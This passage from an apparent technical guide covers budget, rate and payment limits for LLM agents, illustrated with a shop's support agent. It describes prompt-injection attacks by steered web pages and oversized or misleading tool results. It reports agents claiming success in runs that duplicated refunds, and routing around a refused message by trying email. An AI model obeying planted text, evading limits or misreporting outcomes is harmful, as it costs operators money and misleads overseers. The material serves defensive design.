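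The host cannot detect such an error from the reports. If a report is missing, for example because someone cancelled the reply halfway, the host can count the full reservation as spent. It can also do this for every call and never give refunds. The budget would then not depend on usage reports, but because reservations are four to six times the actual cost, most runs would stop far too early.

#### Calls with an unknown outcome

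A request may time out after the provider has done the work. If the host releases the reservation and tries again, it may pay twice but count the cost only once. Chen and colleagues keep the money reserved until the outcome is known. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running long-lived agents. The system releases a reservation only if the call certainly never started. If the outcome stays unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum.

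Under either rule, an attacker who can cause timeouts can tie up part of the budget but cannot make the run exceed it. Every retry needs its own reservation, including those that a client library makes without notifying the host. Zhang acknowledges that Agent libOS falls short here because it counts each logical call once, however many attempts it takes. The host can switch off automatic retries or reserve enough for all of them.

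### Budgets for sub-agents

A sub-agent should have its own spending limit, and its spending should also count towards the limit of the agent that started it. Agent libOS enforces both limits by applying each charge to the agent that acts and to every agent above it, up to the first agent in the run. A call goes ahead only if it fits within all of these agents' limits.

Suppose the shop's agent has a budget of $1.00 and starts a sub-agent to research carrier delays, with a limit of $0.40. The research agent starts another to read one carrier's notices, with a limit of $0.20. This third agent is about to make a call that could cost $0.06.

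| Level | Limit | Spent or reserved so far | With the new call |
|---|---|---|---|
| main agent | $1.00 | $0.70 | $0.76 |
| research agent | $0.40 | $0.36 | $0.42 |
| reader | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.16 |

The host refuses the call because the research agent would exceed its limit, although the reader and the main agent both have money left. The host must reserve money at all three levels at once or at none, because otherwise a refusal at one level could leave money locked at another. Agent libOS also has a preliminary check that rejects clearly too expensive calls without reserving any money. Ten parallel calls could each pass this check and together exceed the limit, so it cannot replace the reservation.

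With this arrangement, the sub-agents' limits can add up to more than the main agent's. The main agent could give three sub-agents $0.50 each and still spend no more than $1.00 in total. Sub-agents that need more money can spend more, but a fast one can leave little for the others. When Khan ran four sub-agents on a shared budget of $0.05, they spent $0.04 in total and completed 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls, a split that nobody had chosen.

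*Concordat* takes each sub-agent's allowance out of the parent's budget at the start, in line with Ye and Tan's rule that shares must not add up to more than the whole. Each sub-agent then has an amount that the others cannot use up. In the tests of parallel calls, however, no sub-agent could run, because each had an equal share of 20 units and a reservation took 31. Under either arrangement, a small limit of its own is particularly useful for a sub-agent that reads untrusted pages, because it restricts what an attacker who steers that sub-agent can spend.

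Budget transfers to sub-agents need checks. An early version of the library in *Concordat* accepted negative allowances, so giving a sub-agent minus $1 increased the parent's budget by $1. The developers fixed this in the next version. They also require a sub-agent to have a limit wherever its parent has one, since an unlimited sub-agent would make the parent's limit meaningless.

### Sizing the budget from legitimate runs

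Bai and colleagues found that agents forecast their own costs poorly. Training does not solve the problem. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict a range for their remaining cost at each step, and even after special training the true cost fell inside the range at most 47% of the time. The host should derive the budget from the records of legitimate runs rather than from the agent's forecasts.

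The total cost of those runs is slightly too low a basis, because the host also needs room for the last reservation. Chen and colleagues therefore measure the demand of a run as the largest value, over all its model calls, of

cost of earlier calls + reservation for this call

For the parcel question, the agent makes four model calls that read 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, and each reply takes 200 tokens, so the run uses 14,800 tokens. Before the last call it has used 9,600. If the reply limit is 1,000, the host must reserve another 6,000 for that call, 5,000 for the input and 1,000 for the reply, which brings the demand to 15,600. A budget of 14,800 would therefore stop the run before its final answer. With a reply limit of 16,000, the demand would be 30,600, about twice what the run uses. The operator should therefore fix the reply limit before measuring demand.

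In simple form, the method then sorts the demand scores of n legitimate tasks and takes the one at rank

(n + 1) × (1 − tail)

rounded up, where the tail is the share of tasks that may exceed the budget. With 99 tasks and a 5% tail, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the budget is the 95th smallest score and four of the 99 tasks needed more. The full method first estimates a baseline from part of the tasks and scores the others by how far they exceed it. It does this separately for each model and type of work, sets a budget for each subtask, and adds a margin of 2%.

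The formula gives no budget when there are too few tasks, because the required rank is then higher than the number of tasks. A 5% tail needs at least 19 tasks, a 1% tail at least 99, and a 0.1% tail at least 999. With its 5,000 trial chats, the shop could use a 0.1% tail and set the budget at the 4,996th smallest demand. A 5% tail would be far too strict for a final stop, since it would interrupt about 50 of every 1,000 legitimate chats.

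Chen and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee how many future tasks will fit within the budget. Even if future tasks resemble the calibration tasks exactly, the true share of them above the 95th score could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7% to 10%, because chance affects which 99 tasks the operator measures. The share can be even higher if customers start asking longer questions or the operator changes the model.

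Failed runs are also a problem because they do not show how much a successful run would have needed, so Chen and colleagues treat their demand as infinite. With 99 tasks and a 5% tail, five failures are enough to make the 95th score infinite, and the method then gives no budget. Few agents are reliable enough to avoid this. In the same paper, an agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash without budgets failed 24% of ordinary test tasks. An operator could repeat the failed tasks until they succeed or leave them out, but leaving them out would probably make the budget too small for the hardest legitimate work.

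A budget set too low can stop legitimate work just before it finishes. Zhang and colleagues ran 24 legitimate workflows, each with ten milestones, under a fixed budget of $0.10. The budget stopped nine of them, all after the ninth milestone, so the operator paid nearly the full price and received nothing. Under a second arrangement, which could release up to $0.16 as the host verified milestones, the median run cost $0.114, more than the fixed budget allowed. The second arrangement completed 22 workflows, compared with 13 under the fixed budget, but the researchers point out that it also allowed more spending, so the test does not show that releasing money by milestones helps.

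Caching also affected these results. The researchers ran every workflow once under each arrangement, and eight of the nine interruptions occurred when the fixed budget went first. The provider found 14.7% of the input in its cache when the fixed budget went first and 42.7% when it went second. An operator who calibrates with repeated test runs may get cheap cached input that a real customer's first message would not, so they should measure demand without an existing cache.

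A budget sized for one attempt works only if the agent cannot get a second budget by failing. Chen and colleagues grant the money for each subtask once, and retrying, restarting, replanning or renaming the agent does not renew it. Money for recovering from errors has to come from a separate, limited fund.

### What a tool result adds to later bills

The cost of a tool result depends on how many calls follow it. If a result of T tokens arrives after call i in a run of N model calls, it adds

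(N − i) × T

input tokens to the rest of the run, which is why a padded result costs most when it comes early.

A budget eventually stops a run that has taken in an oversized result, but the customer still gets no answer. The host can control spending and help the task finish by limiting each result before adding it to the conversation. The simplest rule is a fixed maximum size per result. The host could instead base the limit on a set amount of money divided by the number of calls still allowed. If it allowed $0.12 per result, without caching, it could accept a result of about 1,000 tokens with 29 calls left, or 6,000 tokens with five left.

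TokenOps stores an oversized result in full and gives the model a short reference to it, called a handle. If the agent can use the handle to fetch parts of the result, the host should count each fetch as a tool call and limit how much it returns. Fetching very small parts would raise the cost again, as exe.dev's arithmetic shows.

The host can also shorten results after the agent has used them. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this saves and what problems it causes, using GPT-OSS-120B from Groq and Mistral Small 4 from Mistral. They compared keeping every old result in full, deleting old results, and compressing them to only the facts needed for the task. The host extracted these facts by fixed rules, without another model call. Under all three policies, the model could read the latest result in full.

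The researchers used two sets of 12 tasks, and each task had three tool steps. They measured costs on the first set, where every result repeated the facts found so far, so the agent did not need the old results. They used the second set to test whether the agent could still do its work. Each result in that set held a different record, and the agent needed all of them to calculate a sum, sort a list or find the highest score.

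| | Mistral Small 4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of keeping results, compared with deleting them | 35.9% | 22.3% |
| Extra cost of keeping results, compared with compressing them | 30.0% | 21.2% |
| Tasks solved with compressed results, second set | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Tasks solved with deleted results, second set | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Compressing old text saved nearly as much as deleting it and preserved most of the agent's ability to finish tasks. When all the text was kept, the agent solved at least 10 of the 12 tasks with each model, so compression did little or no harm to success. Deletion is suitable only when the host is certain that the agent no longer needs the text.

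The amounts in this experiment were around a hundredth of a cent per session because the runs had only three tool steps. Longer runs would save more. If the support agent's host replaced each old result with a 100-token summary, forty model calls would read 193,100 input tokens instead of 860,000. The cost would fall from $3.44 to $0.77 without caching, but only from $0.37 to about $0.25 with caching, because rereading old text is already cheap and the provider has to store each new summary.

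The test tasks also suited compression because each record had a known form, so a simple program could pick out the facts that mattered. The shop's host could do the same with an order from `search_orders`, keeping the order number, status and delivery date. A carrier's web page is harder to compress because no fixed rule can identify which sentence will matter later. A model could summarize the page, but the tokens it used would have to count against the run's budget, and text an attacker planted there could influence what the summary keeps.

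### Putting tool charges in the same account

A token budget does not include tool fees. One reply from the support agent could request 100 web searches. At 50 tokens per request, the reply would cost $0.10, and the searches would cost another $1.00. A token budget would count only the reply and, later, the text of the results. Chen and colleagues' separate limits on tool calls prevent endless calls, but they do not give the operator a single maximum cost for a run.

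To get that figure, the host can keep the account in dollars and reserve money for tool calls as it does for model calls. How it calculates the reservation depends on how the tool charges.

| Charge | Amount to reserve | When to settle |
|---|---|---|
| web lookup at a fixed price | $0.01 | when the service answers, even with an error if it still charges |
| text message | $0.05 for each part of the message | when the service reports how many parts it billed |
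| machine rented by the hour | hourly price × longest time the host allows | after the host has confirmed that the machine is off |
| search run by the model provider during a model call | search fee plus the largest amount of text the search can add | with the model call |

When OpenAI runs a search, it charges for the retrieved text as input, but the search happens after the host has measured the prompt. If the host reserves only enough for the text it sent, the bill can exceed the reservation. The host needs a maximum for the number of searches and the amount of retrieved text, or it should run the search itself as an ordinary tool.

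The library in *Concordat* tracks tokens, tool calls and dollars together, but it does not include model prices, so the application has to enter every dollar charge. If the application never does this, the dollar budget never runs out. In an early version, the library's own loop kept running even after the dollar budget had reached zero. An operator can test for both faults by setting a very small dollar budget with a large token budget and checking that the run stops.

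Refunds should have their own budget, separate from model and tool charges. If the shop combined $50 for refunds with $1 for those charges, an attacker could steer a run into spending all $51 on searches and tokens without paying a refund. Separate limits would stop the same run at $1.

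## Limits over time and across sessions, agents and accounts

A per-run limit resets with each new run. If the shop's support agent may refund $50 per run, an attacker who opens 200 chats can collect $10,000 without exceeding the limit in any of them. The attacker may also be able to use a web page to steer the agent in chats opened by 200 honest customers who all ask about the same carrier. To limit such losses, the host needs to keep counts across runs, such as the refunds one customer has received this month, in shared storage that survives a restart.

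### Three ways to count over time

With a fixed window, the host counts actions per calendar hour or day and resets the count to zero when the next window begins. The host needs to store only one number, but an attacker can get twice the cap through by acting just before and just after a reset. If the shop allows 20 refunds a day, an attacker can obtain 20 at 23:55 and 20 more at 00:05, so the shop pays out $2,000 in ten minutes.

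With a sliding window, the host stores the time of each action and counts those in the past 24 hours, so no 24-hour period can contain more than 20 refunds. Storing each timestamp is easy for refunds but takes a lot of storage for millions of requests. A host may therefore keep only the counts for the current and previous windows and use them to estimate the sliding total. At six in the morning, it would add three quarters of yesterday's count to today's.

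The estimate prevents the double burst at midnight, but it can be wrong if the previous day's actions were not evenly spread. If all 20 refunds happened at 23:59 on Monday, the host would allow 19 more at 23:50 on Tuesday, for a total of 39 in under 24 hours. The exact method avoids this error and is worth the extra storage for refunds.

A token bucket holds up to b permits. The permits are called tokens, but they have nothing to do with the tokens a model reads. Each action uses one permit, and the host adds new ones at a rate r until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, the host refuses the action. Any period of length t starts with at most b permits and gains at most r·t, so the number of actions cannot exceed

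b + r·t

A bucket that holds 5 permits and refills at one an hour allows up to 5 + 24 = 29 refunds in a day. The table compares the worst cases for refunds of $50.

| Rule | Most in ten minutes | Most in 24 hours | Most in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per calendar day | 40 ($2,000) | 40 ($2,000) | 620 ($31,000) |
| 20 in any 24 hours | 20 ($1,000) | 20 ($1,000) | 600 ($30,000) |
| bucket of 5, refilled at one an hour | 5 ($250) | 29 ($1,450) | 725 ($36,250) |

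The bucket is the strictest rule over ten minutes but the loosest over a month. A shop can use a bucket to limit how fast it pays refunds and a sliding window to limit the monthly total, and pay a refund only if both limits allow it.

### When a slow rate still does harm

Rate limits work well when the harm fades once the actions stop. The shop's order database, for example, recovers from a burst of searches within seconds. But spending, messages and stored files accumulate. A limit of one text an hour still lets the agent send a customer 24 texts a day, several of them at night. A slow attack is also harder to notice, as Kelly, Glavin and Barrett warned about serverless functions.

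When harm accumulates, the operator should first set a limit on the total. If someone reviews the shop's refunds every week and the shop can accept a loss of $1,000 between reviews, the agent may pay out at most $1,000 in any seven days. Adding an hourly limit can slow the loss but doesn't change the maximum.

### Choosing what to count by

A limit's key is the unit for which the host keeps a separate count, such as a chat session or a customer account. An attacker may be able to obtain more keys, and other people may share the attacker's key.

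| Key | How an attacker gets another allowance | Who else shares the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| chat session | open a new chat | nobody |
| customer account | register or take over another account | nobody, or the owner of the stolen account |
| network address | connect from elsewhere | people in the same office or on the same mobile network |
| agent | start another agent, if each has its own limit | every customer the agent serves |
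| recipient | choose another phone or bank account | anyone with a reason to contact or pay that recipient |
| whole shop | find a way around the host | every customer |

The keys that are hardest for an attacker to multiply tend to be shared by the most people. If the shop allows $1,000 of refunds a day in total, twenty steered chats can use it up, and honest customers have to wait. Limits per recipient have the same weakness on a smaller scale. A malicious customer who enters someone else's phone number can use up that phone's daily texts, so the owner misses a genuine delivery notice.

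The shop can check the limits for several keys before each action and proceed only if the action fits within all of them. It might allow $50 in refunds per run, $100 per customer in any 30 days, and $1,000 per day for the whole shop. One customer could then collect at most $100 in 30 days, however many chats they opened. An attacker with ten accounts could still take $1,000 in one day and block everyone else's refunds that day.

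Splitting the shared allowance reduces this problem. The shop could reserve $700 of the $1,000 for customers whose accounts are more than 30 days old and leave $300 for newer ones. An attacker with new accounts could then take at most $300 a day and could not block refunds to established customers. The attacker could still register accounts a month in advance. The shop can make this more expensive by refunding customers only money they have paid for an order, because every account then needs a purchase.

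Per-customer limits do little against an attacker who steers the chats of honest customers, because each chat counts against a different customer's limit. A limit on how much each recipient can receive helps if the attacker wants all the money sent to one bank account. Otherwise, the shop-wide limit has to cap the loss.

As with run identifiers, the host must take the key from its own records, such as the customer's login, and not from the model. Sub-agents and restarted agents should keep the key of the customer whose request started the work.

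### A gateway with budgets for each person

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that enforces such limits inside the payments company PayPal. The gateway runs on Envoy, an open-source program that relays network traffic. In September 2026 it served more than 12,000 developers and processed about 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models.

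The gateway keeps a running cost for each user, model and period, where the period is a calendar day, week or month. A budget is a rule about sums of these costs. For example, a monthly budget for the most expensive models adds up what a user has spent on every model with that label. A rule created on the 20th can count spending since the 1st, because the gateway has already recorded it. It may therefore block some people immediately, so PayPal first runs new rules in a mode that only logs what they would have done.

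A user who reaches the budget for one family of models can keep using the others, so interrupting a legitimate user by mistake is less disruptive. As with any fixed window, calendar periods let someone spend two daily budgets in quick succession, one just before midnight and one just after. PayPal can combine daily, weekly and monthly budgets, so that person would still have to stay within the weekly and monthly limits.

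When an agent platform calls the gateway for an employee, it presents a signed credential naming that person, and the platform cannot choose the name. The credential can also include a budget for an entire workflow, shared by everyone who uses that workflow. The gateway applies this budget as well as each person's own, so adding users does not raise the workflow's spending limit.

The shop could copy much of this but could not rely on it alone. PayPal's personal budgets cover calls made for a person, while business applications such as a support agent fall under separate rules. The personal budgets also cover only model calls, although PayPal is working on extending the gateway to tools. PayPal's users are employees with a company login, which an outsider cannot create by filling in a form.

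The gateway also records the cost after the model replies instead of reserving it beforehand, so parallel requests can exceed the budget. It may also miss the cost of interrupted replies, because it updates its budgets from token counts that arrive at the end of a reply, and a client may disconnect before then. Sasidharan and colleagues moved their permanent usage records to a log that includes interrupted requests, but they do not say whether the budgets include them.

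If a client disconnects early, Anthropic's own gateway for Claude applications still charges an estimate for the text it has already sent. However, the gateway applies group limits to each member separately, so a limit of $100 a day for a group of thirty contractors lets them spend $3,000 a day in total.

### Caps at model and cloud providers

Customers of model and cloud providers have to distinguish alerts, which send a message while spending continues, from caps, which make further requests fail.

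According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a customer can set a monthly limit for an organization or one of its projects, but the limit stops traffic only if the customer turns on hard enforcement. The feature has changed since OpenAI introduced project limits in May 2024, when the interface text quoted by Willison (2024) said that requests above the limit would be rejected. In a later forum post, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer reported receiving a warning email for a project with a $1 limit while the project kept accepting calls. The customer also reported being able to change the limit from an account that was not supposed to have permission. An operator should therefore test a cap by setting a very low one and exceeding it, and should check that the agent's own credentials cannot raise it.

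Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers. Customers can set lower caps for the organization or for a workspace, a part of the account with its own keys. A cap on the default workspace may not cover some usage, including sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents, but the organization's cap does.

On 16 September 2026, AWS announced monthly spending caps on individual projects, which so far are available only to a limited number of customers. Google Cloud introduced its caps in July and made them generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). Each Google Cloud cap covers one service in one project, and only four services qualify (Google Cloud, *Manage spend cap budgets*).

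| Provider | What one cap covers | Active without any action by the customer | What stops at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | an organization or project | only a usage limit that OpenAI assigns | API requests |
| Anthropic | an organization or workspace | only the cap of a standard tier | API requests |
| AWS | a project | no | everything running in the project |
| Google Cloud | one service in one project | no | new requests to that service |

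The last column matters for agents that can rent machines. AWS's cap would have switched off the five large machines in the DN42 case. Google's cap leaves rented machines running, so they would have continued to cost money.

None of these caps identifies the shop's customers, so the shop still has to count by customer itself.

#### Delays in metering

A spending cap can act only on costs the provider has already counted, so spending can exceed the cap by roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the delay before the cap takes effect. OpenAI warns that enforcement is not instant and that spending can slightly exceed the limit. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, promises that caps on AI services act "within minutes". Google charges the customer for anything spent in the meantime and recommends setting the cap slightly below the true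 limit.

Home-made caps built on billing data can be much slower. *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide to limiting use of AWS's model service, gives a delay of about an hour for its cheaper method. The accounting agent described earlier spent $50,000 in less than an hour, so that method might not have stopped it. A five-minute delay would have led to an overshoot of about $4,200. Kelly (2026), in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, reports that AWS has since announced a gateway for the service that lets administrators set dollar limits for users and groups.

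A provider's rate limits slow spending but are too high to replace a spending cap. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows two million input tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5. At $4 per million, that is $480 an hour, so an agent could use up the tier's $500 monthly limit in little more than an hour. Tokens that the provider reads from its cache do not count towards this rate limit, although they make up much of the bill for a long run.

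#### Resets and restarts

The monthly caps use fixed windows, so a $500 cap can allow $1,000 of spending around midnight at the end of the month, $500 just before the reset and $500 just after. If an attacker uses up the cap on the 2nd, the agent stays offline for about four weeks unless someone raises it.

Restarting a service can also remove its protection. After an administrator lifts a Google cap, it does not apply again that month unless the administrator also increases the amount. If the administrator lifts the cap to help waiting customers without doing so, and the attack hasn't been stopped, it can continue with no cap. On AWS, the lowest cap a customer may choose depends partly on the previous month's spending, so a high bill one month can prevent the customer from setting a low cap the next.

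### Whether caps should be on by default

In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison argues that every service with usage-based prices should have a hard spending cap by default. His main reason is that coding agents make it easy to start services that cost money. A warning email doesn't help a customer who is asleep while the spending continues. Customers who want no cap could remove it by ticking a box to accept responsibility for the charges.

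Willison also considers the objection that businesses do not want their applications to fail when a budget runs out, but expects most to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. That is plausible for a personal project or a trial. But a hospital or a shop may lose more from an outage of its booking system or checkout than from the bill, and an attacker can cause that outage by using up the budget.

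AWS's documentation supports part of the objection. It describes reaching the cap as disruptive and recommends caps mainly for experiments and learning, or production systems that can tolerate a brief pause. If the customer takes no action for 90 days after a pause, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

Wrong figures can also trigger caps. In July 2026 a faulty configuration change inflated AWS's cost estimates, and some customers saw bills in the quadrillions of dollars. According to the technology news site The Stack, the false figures set off budget alerts. Automatic caps that relied on the same figures would have shut down systems whose real spending was normal.

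These risks are a reason to limit what a cap can shut down, but not to leave accounts uncapped by default. The shop can put its support agent and its checkout in separate projects, so that the checkout keeps running when the agent reaches its cap. Limits per customer can then stop most attacks before they reach the project's cap. New account holders who have not yet set up these protections are the most likely to benefit from a default cap.

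### Limits on payments

Refunds and purchases that the agent makes through a bank or card company need a limit on their total as well as on each payment.

Early protocols for agent payments focused on individual payments. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published in September 2025, gave a merchant a payment credential for one purchase, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. In the original version of x402, which Coinbase published the same year for paying for web requests, an agent signed a separate authorization for each payment. These rules prevent a merchant from charging more than the agent agreed to or using an authorization twice, but an attacker who steers the agent can still make it agree to another purchase. Whoever issues the credentials or holds the wallet therefore has to track total spending across purchases.

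PayPal's workflow budget uses a signed credential that carries a limit on total spending. The gateway that receives the credential tracks the spending, so presenting the credential again does not reset the budget. AWS allows a customer with a spend limit to buy only one internet domain every 24 hours, and refuses the purchase if its price doesn't fit within the limit.

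## What happens when a limit is reached

When a run reaches a limit, the host has to decide what to do about the next call, the rest of the run and any action already in progress. Its response should stop the harm and still help the customer where possible, without giving an attacker a new way to cause trouble.

### Choosing a response

| Response | Suitable for | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
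| refuse the call and tell the model | cheap calls the task may not need, such as another web lookup | make the agent try again, at the price of a model call each time |
| delay the call | load that a service recovers from, such as a burst of order searches | keep the total rising slowly |
| switch to read-only tools | suspected steering while the customer still needs information | run up token costs with free searches |
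| ask a person | serious actions that may be legitimate, such as a refund above the quota | waste the reviewer's time or obtain a careless approval |
| end the run | total spending, or a loop that continues after a refusal | leave the customer without an answer |

A refusal can start another loop because the model may repeat the call or try to get around the refusal. If the host refuses a text message, for example, the agent may try email. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. The shop's host can do this by blocking all messaging tools for the rest of the run and telling the model that it has done so. It should also count refusals and end the run after two or three.

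In read-only mode, the host should keep only `search_orders` available and still enforce the step cap. It should remove `web_lookup` even though that tool changes nothing in the shop's records, because it costs a cent and brings in text that strangers wrote.

Before ending a run, the host can send the customer a fixed message with a link to the order page and a way to reach staff. This uses no tokens, and an attacker cannot influence the wording. If the shop wants the model to write the last message, the host has to reserve money for it, which would be $0.18 for a conversation of 32,000 tokens.

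### Limits as a way to deny service

As with caps on serverless accounts, an attacker may want the limit to take effect because it stops the service. Chen and colleagues measured both the loss of service and the reduction in token use on 127 test tasks. Without an attack, the agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of the tasks, with or without their framework. They then added up to four 128 KiB blocks of misleading text to each task's conversation. Under this attack, the framework reduced token use by 22.5%, from 274,700 to 212,800 tokens per task, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 57% to 43%. The framework therefore made the attack more effective for an attacker who wanted to stop the service.

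The trade-off was much better when the attack was a single oversized tool result. At 512 KiB, the framework reduced token use by 76.9%, from 912,800, and task completion was only 3 percentage points (about four tasks) lower than without it. How much a limit reduces completion therefore depends on the attack. Interruptions also cost money, since having staff answer the customer may cost more than the tokens saved.

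Giving each task its own allowance limits the damage an attack can do. Suppose the shop divides a $1.00 run budget into $0.30 for finding the order, $0.40 for researching the carrier and $0.30 for informing the customer. A malicious carrier page can use up only the $0.40, so the agent can still text the customer the delivery date from the order record. With a single budget, the page could also have used up the money for the text.

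This works only if the attacker's text is not carried into later subtasks. If the last subtask took four model calls and each reread a 20,000-token page, the page alone would cost $0.32 without caching, more than the whole allowance. When a subtask is completed, Chen and colleagues' host replaces its conversation with a short set of facts selected by fixed rules. The shop's host should do the same when a subtask runs out of money.

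The later subtask must also be able to start without the failed one. In Chen and colleagues' framework, a plan can allow the next subtask to start once either of two earlier ones is complete. For the parcel question, the shop could accept a delivery date from either the carrier or the order record.

### Actions with an unclear outcome

If a run ends or a service times out during a refund, the refund may have failed, it may have gone through but the confirmation was lost, or the payment service may still be processing it. If the agent tries again without checking, the customer may be refunded twice.

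Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicate actions in 25,930 runs with nine models and simulated services for billing, email and other work. When a request had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked the service's records first. When the request was still in progress, they caused a duplicate in 56% of runs, because the check found nothing, the agent tried again, and both requests took effect. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%.

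Li proves that checking cannot solve the problem of delayed requests by itself. An agent must retry at some point to complete the task after a real failure. A delayed request looks exactly like a failed one until it takes effect, so the agent retries in that case too. Waiting helps only if the longest possible delay is known. When requests took effect after 90 seconds, a rule that waited two minutes before checking avoided duplicates and completed the task in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour did so in only 84%.

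The better solution is an idempotency key, the kind of request key mentioned earlier. The service stores it with the outcome and returns that outcome if the same key arrives again, so the host can safely resend the request. When Li's services accepted keys for every action that needed one, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In tests with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key out of its first attempt or changed it for the retry.

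The host, not the model, should therefore manage the keys. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and, in some prompts, a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose correctly. An attacker who writes tool results could presumably plant a misleading key of this kind.

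*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the arguments and the time period, so the key changes if the model rewords an argument or the retry falls in the next period. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) uses only selected fields and returns the first result for any repeat within 24 hours. If the shop selected only the order number, a customer with two damaged items in one order would get the second refund a day late. The host can avoid both problems by assigning a key when it first accepts a refund and handling any retry itself. Until the outcome is clear, it should refuse new refunds on that order.

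Keys protect a payment only while the service stores them, which is 24 hours in Liu and colleagues' scenario. Some services do not require them. According to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), the Agentic Commerce Protocol requires a key in its ordinary web interface but not in its MCP version. A valid MCP request can therefore lack a key, and sending it again can duplicate the payment and the order.

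Without a key, the host has to check the service's records before any retry. Chen and colleagues allow a retry only after confirming that the action did not happen. If the outcome remains unclear, the shop could pass the case to staff. The risk of duplicates is another reason to switch off automatic retries in client libraries. In Li's tests, such retries reduced the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%.

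The wording of the host's messages also affects what the agent does. Li tested a safeguard that told the model it would check before any identical retry. With this safeguard, GPT-6 Sol asked a person for help in 3% of runs with delayed requests, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The host should report that the outcome is unknown without promising a check that may fail. It also needs to compare the payment records with the intended refunds after the run, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs with duplicates.

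### Recovery from a pool that never refills

After an interruption, a second attempt may save the task. Chen and colleagues reserve 10% of the run's token cap for such attempts and allow at most three per run. All subtasks share this recovery pool, and neither a successful attempt nor a restart refills it. Because the pool is part of the cap, recovery cannot raise the run's maximum token use.

Before a recovery attempt, the host stops ordinary work and establishes which actions took effect. It then builds a new, shorter conversation from verified facts, leaving out any results it has isolated as suspect. In the shop's example, a recovery pool of $0.10 could not cover one call with the old 32,000-token conversation, but it would cover four calls if the new conversation started at 3,000 tokens.

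The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-Flash, combining all strengths of each attack.

| Attack | Tasks completed with recovery | Tasks completed without recovery | Subtasks recovered, of those attempted | Share of pool used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text that stays in the conversation | 58% | 21% | 77% | 39% |
| one oversized tool result | 64% | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| false timeout errors | 55% | 31% | 59% | 32% |

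Recovery made a large difference, but much of it came from repairing interruptions that the framework itself had caused. Even under the strongest version of the first attack, the unprotected agent completed 57% of tasks, compared with 21% for the framework without recovery. Strict budgets without a way to recover may therefore disrupt service more than the attack alone would.

The test also made recovery easier than it might be in practice. The attacker could interfere at most four times per task, and only once with an oversized result. The false timeouts blocked each call before it reached the tool, so the host never had to deal with an action that might have taken effect. A persistent attacker could use up all three attempts and make the task fail, but spending would stay within the cap.

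Accounts that refill automatically have no such maximum. *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a coding agent that kept reviewing the same data while its owner was travelling. The account bought $5 of credit whenever it ran low, more than 20 times on some days, and the final bill was just under $500. *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a software executive whose account recharged by $1,000 each time it ran out of credit. He noticed that a weekend of coding had cost $1,000. In both cases, a low or empty balance triggered another payment instead of stopping the agent. Accounts with automatic top-ups should have a limit on the number of top-ups per month.

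### Releasing money after verified progress

A host can also start with a small budget and release more as it verifies progress. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the host raised the limit to $0.13 after seven of ten milestones and to $0.16 after all ten. The agent completed 22 of 24 tasks this way, compared with 13 under a fixed $0.10 budget, but the higher spending ceiling could explain the gain.

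Tool errors caused two failures under each arrangement, so the fixed budget's nine interruptions account for the whole difference. The interruptions came so late that a few more cents would probably have been enough to finish the tasks, whatever rule released the money.

A fixed budget of $0.16 would have allowed at least as much spending at every point, so there is no reason to expect the progress rule to complete more tasks. The progress rule might lose less money on bad runs, because a steered run that never reached the seventh milestone would stop at about $0.10 instead of $0.16. The experiment included no attacks, so it did not measure this benefit.

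### Asking a person

A person can approve a legitimate action that a fixed limit would block, but needs to see the agent's earlier actions as well as the next one. Suppose the support agent has made three refunds on three different orders in nine minutes, for a total of $45, and now requests a $20 refund on order 10482. The $20 refund looks harmless on its own, so the approval request should also show the pattern of earlier refunds and the new total of $65 next to the $50 limit. The host should take these facts from its own records, not from the model.

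Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such information helps. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four versions of an approval screen to decide on six legitimate and six unsafe requests. In many of the unsafe requests, the proposed action broke the user's rules only when combined with earlier steps.

| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
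|---|---|---|---|
| short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| details, the user's rules and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

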